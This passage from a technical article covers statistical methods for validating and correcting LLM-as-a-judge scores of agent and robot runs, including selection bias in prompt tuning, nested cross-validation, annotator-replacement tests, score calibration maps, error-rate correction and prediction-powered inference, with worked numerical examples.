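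The later standard may well be better, since the rater has noticed something about the robot that nobody had considered. Researchers can let raters settle their criteria on a pilot batch, write the criteria down and then use them to rate the whole main sample. To check for further drift, they can show the rater some early runs again near the end. Both steps require extra ratings, and a later version of the robot may still do something that the written criteria don't cover.

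### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against selection bias is a test set that researchers use only once. This leaves fewer runs for tuning and widens the margin of error. Holding out 100 of 200 runs gives a margin of 7.8 points at 80% agreement. Testing ten prompts on those 100 runs and reporting the best would bring back a bias of about 4 points, even if the prompts' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

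Nested cross-validation uses every run for both purposes. With 200 runs, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the runs into five groups of 40, keeping all runs of a task together.
2. Set one group aside and carry out the whole prompt search on the other 160 runs, including the choice of the winner.
3. Score the winner on the 40 runs set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four groups and combine the 200 verdicts.
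5. Search once more on all 200 runs to produce the prompt for actual use.

The prompt search has to be repeated within each round of cross-validation. If researchers choose a prompt using all 200 runs and then cross-validate it, they only average its scores on the five groups, which gives the inflated score they already had. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section on choosing variables for statistical models, also explains that resampling can't measure the effect of a selection made outside it.

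The method requires six searches instead of one. If a search tries 50 prompts, that means about 50,000 judge calls instead of 10,000. The result also describes the search procedure, not the final prompt, which has not been tested on unseen runs. The method works only for automatic searches, because a person who revises the prompt by hand can't forget the runs they read for the first group before starting on the second.

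Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the others, so it compares both with the same labels. It needs at least three raters, and they recommend 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three trained raters each score 100 runs. With the first rater left out, the judge agrees less well than that rater with the other two on 12 runs, better on 8 and equally well on 80. The rater is ahead by 4 points. The test does not require the judge to be ahead. It allows a handicap ε, because a judge is cheaper, and asks whether the rater's lead is significantly smaller than ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With ε = 0.15,

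t = (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.045 = −2.5,

which gives p = 0.008. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters in this way, after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the other two comparisons gave the same result, this judge would pass. With the same percentages on only 50 runs, p would be 0.045 each time and the judge would fail after the correction.

The choice of ε can decide whether a judge passes. With ε = 0.1, the judge in the example would fail even on 100 runs. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A pass therefore means that the judge is not worse than a person by more than the researchers were willing to accept. Collecting the ratings may also take a long time. If three people each rate 100 runs at two minutes per run, they spend 10 hours in total. At 25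 minutes per run, which is typical for the long agent logs in *Counsel*, they spend 125 hours.

The original test requires the same raters to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement among the three labels changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 among people, it can fall no lower than 0.56 with the judge included.

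In simulations with 100 items, judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. One real dataset, of small photographs, also had independent correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if alpha among people is below 0.2. When people hardly agree, even a judge that answers at random can pass. The test also can't detect mistakes that people and the judge share.

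Neither test removes selection bias. With one standard prompting method, judges passed in 71 of the 201 pairings of a model and a dataset. When Omar and colleagues counted a pass with any of up to five methods, the total rose to 95. Some of the extra 24 may have passed by luck, because each pairing had several chances on the same items. A team that tuned its prompt should run either test on ratings it did not use for tuning.

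### The case for tuning anyway

Selection bias inflates the winner's score, but the winner can still be a better prompt. Suppose the true agreement of 20 candidate prompts varies with a standard deviation of τ, and the noise specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of s = SE × √(1 − ρ). On average, the winner's score exceeds the average prompt's true agreement by

e × √(τ² + s²),

while its true agreement exceeds that average by

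e × τ² / √(τ² + s²).

The table assumes an average agreement of 80%, τ = 3 points and ρ = 0.5. The normal approximation is rough for 15 runs.

| Rated runs | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 9.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 15 | 14.7 points | 2.1 points |

Tuning on fewer runs increases the apparent gain and reduces the true gain, though the true gain stays positive. Researchers who tune on 50 runs should expect a better judge than an average prompt would give them, but they should not trust the score that led them to choose its prompt. If the prompts barely differ, tuning can't improve the judge much. With τ = 1 point, even 200 runs give a true gain of only 0.8 points, against an apparent gain of 4.2.

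These gains are relative to the average candidate prompt. A prompt that a careful person has already written may be better than average, so it should be among the candidates. The calculation also assumes that the judge will later score runs like the rated ones, and distribution shift can make that assumption false.

Prompts can differ by much more than 3 points, and it is hard to predict which will be better. Calderon and colleagues added four random exemplars to several judges' prompts and tested the judges on repeated samples of 100 items with three raters. For GPT-4o mini rating summaries, the average share of raters that the judge beat rose from 0 to 0.77. For GPT-4o rating emotional support given to queer teenagers, it fell from 0.55 to 0.03. A team that added exemplars because they usually help, without checking the new judge against human ratings, could have made it much worse.

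Small samples are also good at revealing common misunderstandings, which may be the most valuable thing to fix. If a judge misreads a situation that occurs in 10% of runs, 50 random runs have a 99.5% chance of including at least one example. The chance is 92% for a situation in 5% of runs and 39% for one in 1% of runs. One clear example can be enough for a person to see that the rubric doesn't cover mugs lying on their side, though a single run is far too little data to show a significant change in agreement.

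## Other ways to use the same human ratings

Researchers with 100 or 200 rated runs can use them to correct the judge's output instead of tuning its prompt. A score map converts each of the judge's scores into the one people would probably have given. An error-rate correction and prediction-powered inference change only an average, such as an agent's success rate, and don't show which runs the judge got wrong. The published tests below used judges of text, so the robot examples are calculations, not experimental results.

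### Mapping the judge's scores to human ones

A simple map comes from van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. They write each score as a row of zeros with a single 1, which gives a matrix Z for the judge and a matrix Y for people, and compute

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY.

The constant λ is tiny and only keeps the inverse defined, so each entry of W is almost exactly the share of items with a given judge score that people gave a particular score. For each judge score, the map returns the human score with the largest share, so it works as a lookup table. If the judge scored 20 items 4 and people scored 12 of them 3, the map changes every future 4 to a 3.

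The team used 100 labelled items per task, or a quarter of the items for smaller tasks. Across 29 tasks and three judge models, accuracy on other items rose by an average of 142% relative to its starting level. For Claude 3 Sonnet the average was 117%, but two tasks on which accuracy rose from about 5% to 80% account for 103 of those 117 points. Its median gain across the tasks was 5 percentage points.

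Even the two large gains may be less useful than they look. On one of these tasks, rating the fluency of summaries, all three models ended with about 80% accuracy. If people gave 80% of the summaries the same score, a map that gave every summary that score would reach this accuracy with a kappa of zero.

A lookup table can do little to improve pass-or-fail verdicts. On OSCAR's 100 balanced clips, most of the judge's passes and most of its fails were right, so the table would change none of them. If only 5% of runs succeeded, most of the passes would be wrong, and the table would change them all to fails. Accuracy would rise from 89% to 95%, but the judge would be useless because every run would be marked as a fail.

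Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use more of the judge's information. Their model, Bridge, starts from the probability that the judge assigns to each score and converts these probabilities into a single number ℓ. It then estimates

P(human score ≤ k) = σ(αₖ − z), where z = (ℓ − γx) / β.

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the α values are the boundaries between adjacent scores, and x stands for optional features such as answer length. Fitting the model to human labels gives α, β and γ.

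With pass-or-fail labels, ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of success that the judge gives a run, and the chance that people pass the run is σ(z − α). Suppose the fit gives α = −1 and β = 1.25, with no features. A judge's probability of 40% then becomes 66%, so the run now passes, while a run at 20% rises to 47% and still fails. This correction could help a judge like RoboJev, whose probabilities were often too low in new labs.

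Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Bridge to between 20 and 320 labels for six judges. Averaged over the judges, it improved accuracy and made the probabilities more reliable on both of their datasets. They report the gains as curves, without a single summary number. An ordinary logistic regression on the same probabilities also beat the raw scores, though Bridge did better on one dataset. Adding features can also change the order of the items. For example, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did, and Bridge can correct for that.

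Quantile matching is a third kind of map, which Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, applied to model judges. Its formula is

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of items that the judge scores j or lower, and F_H is the same for people. Suppose the judge gives 20 runs a 3, 30 runs a 4 and 50 runs a 5, while people give 20 runs a 2, 30 runs a 3 and 50 runs a 4. The map lowers every score by one point.

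On held-out items from five datasets, the median error on a five-point scale fell by 31%, from about 0.77 to 0.53, and exact matches rose from about 42% to 55%. The true gains may be slightly smaller, because the team appears to report the best point on each learning curve. With 200 labels, the error was about the same as with all of them, and with 100 it was only about 2% worse. The remaining error was largest on a dataset where every item had its own rubric, whichever map the team used.

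Calibration didn't change the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, which stayed at 0.49. Quantile matching uses only the two distributions of scores, so it would produce the same map if the judge had assigned its scores to the runs at random. A close match between the distributions is therefore no evidence that the judge's scores separate good runs from bad ones.

Maps based on scores alone cannot separate two runs with the same score. If the judge gives a 5 to one run with the dishwasher door closed and another with it ajar, both get the same new score. Adding a rule about door gaps to the judging prompt could separate them.

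### Correcting a success rate

The share of runs that OSCAR's judge passes is q = 0.10 + 0.56p, where p is the true success rate. For any judge with recall R and specificity S, the same equation is

q = (1 − S) + (R + S − 1)p.

Solving for p gives

p = (q + S − 1) / (R + S − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. OSCAR's judge has a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90. If it passes 400 of 1,000 new runs, the corrected success rate is 0.30 / 0.56, or about 54%.

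The two error rates are themselves estimates, from 50 successes and 50 failures. With n new runs, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² S(1 − S)/m₀ + p² R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)².

| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected rate of 40% | 37–43% |
| Corrected rate, if recall and specificity were known exactly | 48–59% |
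| Corrected rate, with both estimated from 100 clips | 38–69% |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on a biased estimate. Judging a million new runs would narrow the last interval only to 39–68%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 clips. If the judge is only slightly better than chance, the divisor R + S − 1 is close to zero, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

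People could instead label 100 of the new runs, chosen at random, and ignore the judge. The margin would then be about 10 points, compared with 15 for the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than this with the same number of labels. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% even in the most favourable case, when half the runs succeed. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though one was good enough on another dataset.

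The correction is more useful when the labels already exist. It lets researchers reuse the 100 clips for a new robot policy with a different success rate, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. These may change, since one agent's failures can be harder to spot than another's.

Suppose two policies both succeed in 50% of runs. The judge's recall is 0.66 for the first but 0.80 for the second, perhaps because the second moves more slowly and the camera captures more. The judge passes 38% of the first policy's runs and 45% of the second's. Correcting both pass rates with the first policy's recall of 0.66 gives 50% and 62.5%, which widens the false gap from 7 points to 12.5.

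Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with two language models answering biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it was 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw scores. Correcting those scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, still in the wrong direction, with an interval that excluded zero. With a second judge, the corrected gap was 21.8 points, also in the wrong direction.

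Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the first judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. For one model, this judge's R + S − 1 was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends estimating R + S − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ before using the same error rates for all models. That check needs human labels for every model, which offsets part of the reduction in human labelling.

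### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It combines many judge scores with a few human ones without estimating recall or specificity:

estimate = mean judge score on the unlabelled runs + mean of (human score − judge score) on the labelled runs.

Suppose the judge passes 40% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. On another 100 runs, drawn at random from the same collection, people pass 54 and the judge passes 41. The judge is 13 points too low on the labelled runs, so the estimate is 40% + 13% = 53%.

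The 95% margin is 9.5 points, hardly better than the 9.8 points from the 100 human labels alone. The judge's mistakes add nearly as much noise as its scores remove. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight:

estimate = mean human score + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled runs − judge's mean on labelled runs).

If λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value as

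λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(h, j) / Var(j),

where n is the number of unlabelled runs, m the number of labelled ones, h the human score and j the judge's. Suppose that 36 of the judge's 41 passes on the labelled runs were right. Then λ is 0.52 and the estimate is 53.5%, with a margin of 8.2 points.

Their variance formula also shows how many labels the method saves. The variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by

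1 − ρ² × n/(n + m),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In the example ρ² is 0.32, so the variance falls by 29%. The 1,000 judge scores are worth about 41 extra human labels.

| Squared correlation with people | Labels needed to match 100 human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 |
| 0.32 | 68 |
| 0.40 | 60 |
| 0.67 | 33 |

The table assumes an unlimited number of unlabelled runs. The last row corresponds roughly to the best judge in MobileJudgeBench. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on simulations that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report a result from fewer than 15 human labels.

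Chen and colleagues tested the methods on chatbot comparisons with about 40 to 50 human labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate correction. The usual formula for human labels alone would give narrower intervals, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges in this test were weak, with R + S − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46, so PPI++ could gain little precision from them.

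*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the original method to rank language models. With 5% of the answers labelled, it reports a correlation of 0.77 (interval 0.45 to 0.89) with the true ranking on one set of science questions. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people rate single documents but the final score applies to a whole query. Agent researchers face a similar mismatch when people label the steps of a run but the reported score is for the whole run.

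Correcting the average matters even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of these errors was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a test is more likely to detect a small bias when there is little random error.

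Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to resemble the unlabelled ones in their success rate as well as in how the judge scores them. Suppose researchers use OSCAR's balanced clips to correct the judge's scores for a policy that succeeds in 20% of runs. The judge passes 21% of that policy's runs. On the clips, people passed 50% and the judge passed 38%, so prediction-powered inference adds 12 points and estimates a success rate of 33%. The error-rate correction gives the correct 20% if the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the policy's runs as on the clips.

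Comparing two agents therefore requires a random labelled sample from each. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ used separate labels for each model. With both judges, it got the direction of the gap between the models right, but its estimates of the gap's size were about three times too large.

### Choosing between tuning and correction

| Use of the labels | What it repairs | Runs to label |
|---|---|---|
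| Prompt tuning | Individual scores, including their order | Runs like those the judge will score, perhaps with extra hard cases |
| Score map | Mainly the level of individual scores | Runs like those the judge will score |
| Error-rate correction | An average | Successes and failures on which the judge has the same error rates as on the new runs |
| Prediction-powered inference | An average | A random sample of the runs in the average |

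A team that wants to filter training data or reward an agent needs better individual scores, so correcting the average won't help. If the team only needs one success rate, tuning has to improve the judge a lot to justify the labels it uses. Suppose a team has 200 labels, very many unlabelled runs and a judge with ρ² = 0.32. Using all the labels for PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as 200 / (1 − 0.32) = 294 labels would give without a judge. If the team uses 100 labels for tuning, the other 100 give the same precision only if tuning raises ρ² to 0.66. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between OSCAR's judge and the best one in MobileJudgeBench. With 50 labels for tuning, ρ² would have to reach 0.49. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the tuned prompt also works on the next agent.

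There is little direct evidence on how the methods compare when they use the same labels. Van den Burg and colleagues added one example per score to the prompt. This changed average agreement by less than 2% for each of the three models, far less than their map did, but they did not search for good examples or rewrite the instructions. They expect prompt optimisation and mapping to work together but did not test the combination. Subasic and colleagues leave open whether the map would need fewer labels with a better prompt.

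The methods correct different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. The team should first tune the prompt and then freeze it, because a map or an error rate measured with the old prompt may be wrong for the new one. It should then estimate the correction from labels that were not used for tuning. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely keep these two sets of labels separate.

Suppose a tuned judge's pass rate is 8 points too low on new runs but only 3 points too low on the tuning runs, because the search favoured a prompt that matched the tuning labels. If the team reuses those labels for prediction-powered inference, it adds 3 points instead of 8 and reports a success rate 5 points too low. The confidence interval will also be too narrow. Selection bias then affects the agent's reported success rate as well as the judge's agreement.

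A simple map from judge scores to human scores has much less freedom to fit chance patterns than a prompt search. Chen and colleagues used the same labels to estimate the average human score for each judge score and to correct the overall mean, and their intervals still had about the right coverage in simulations. For an automatic prompt search, a team can avoid setting aside half the labels by dividing them into five groups, as in nested cross-validation. For each group, the team searches for a prompt on the other four and uses the remaining group to correct that prompt's scores on the unlabelled runs. It then averages the five corrected estimates. This uses every label for both searching and correction, but it requires five searches, and the judge has to score all the unlabelled runs five times.
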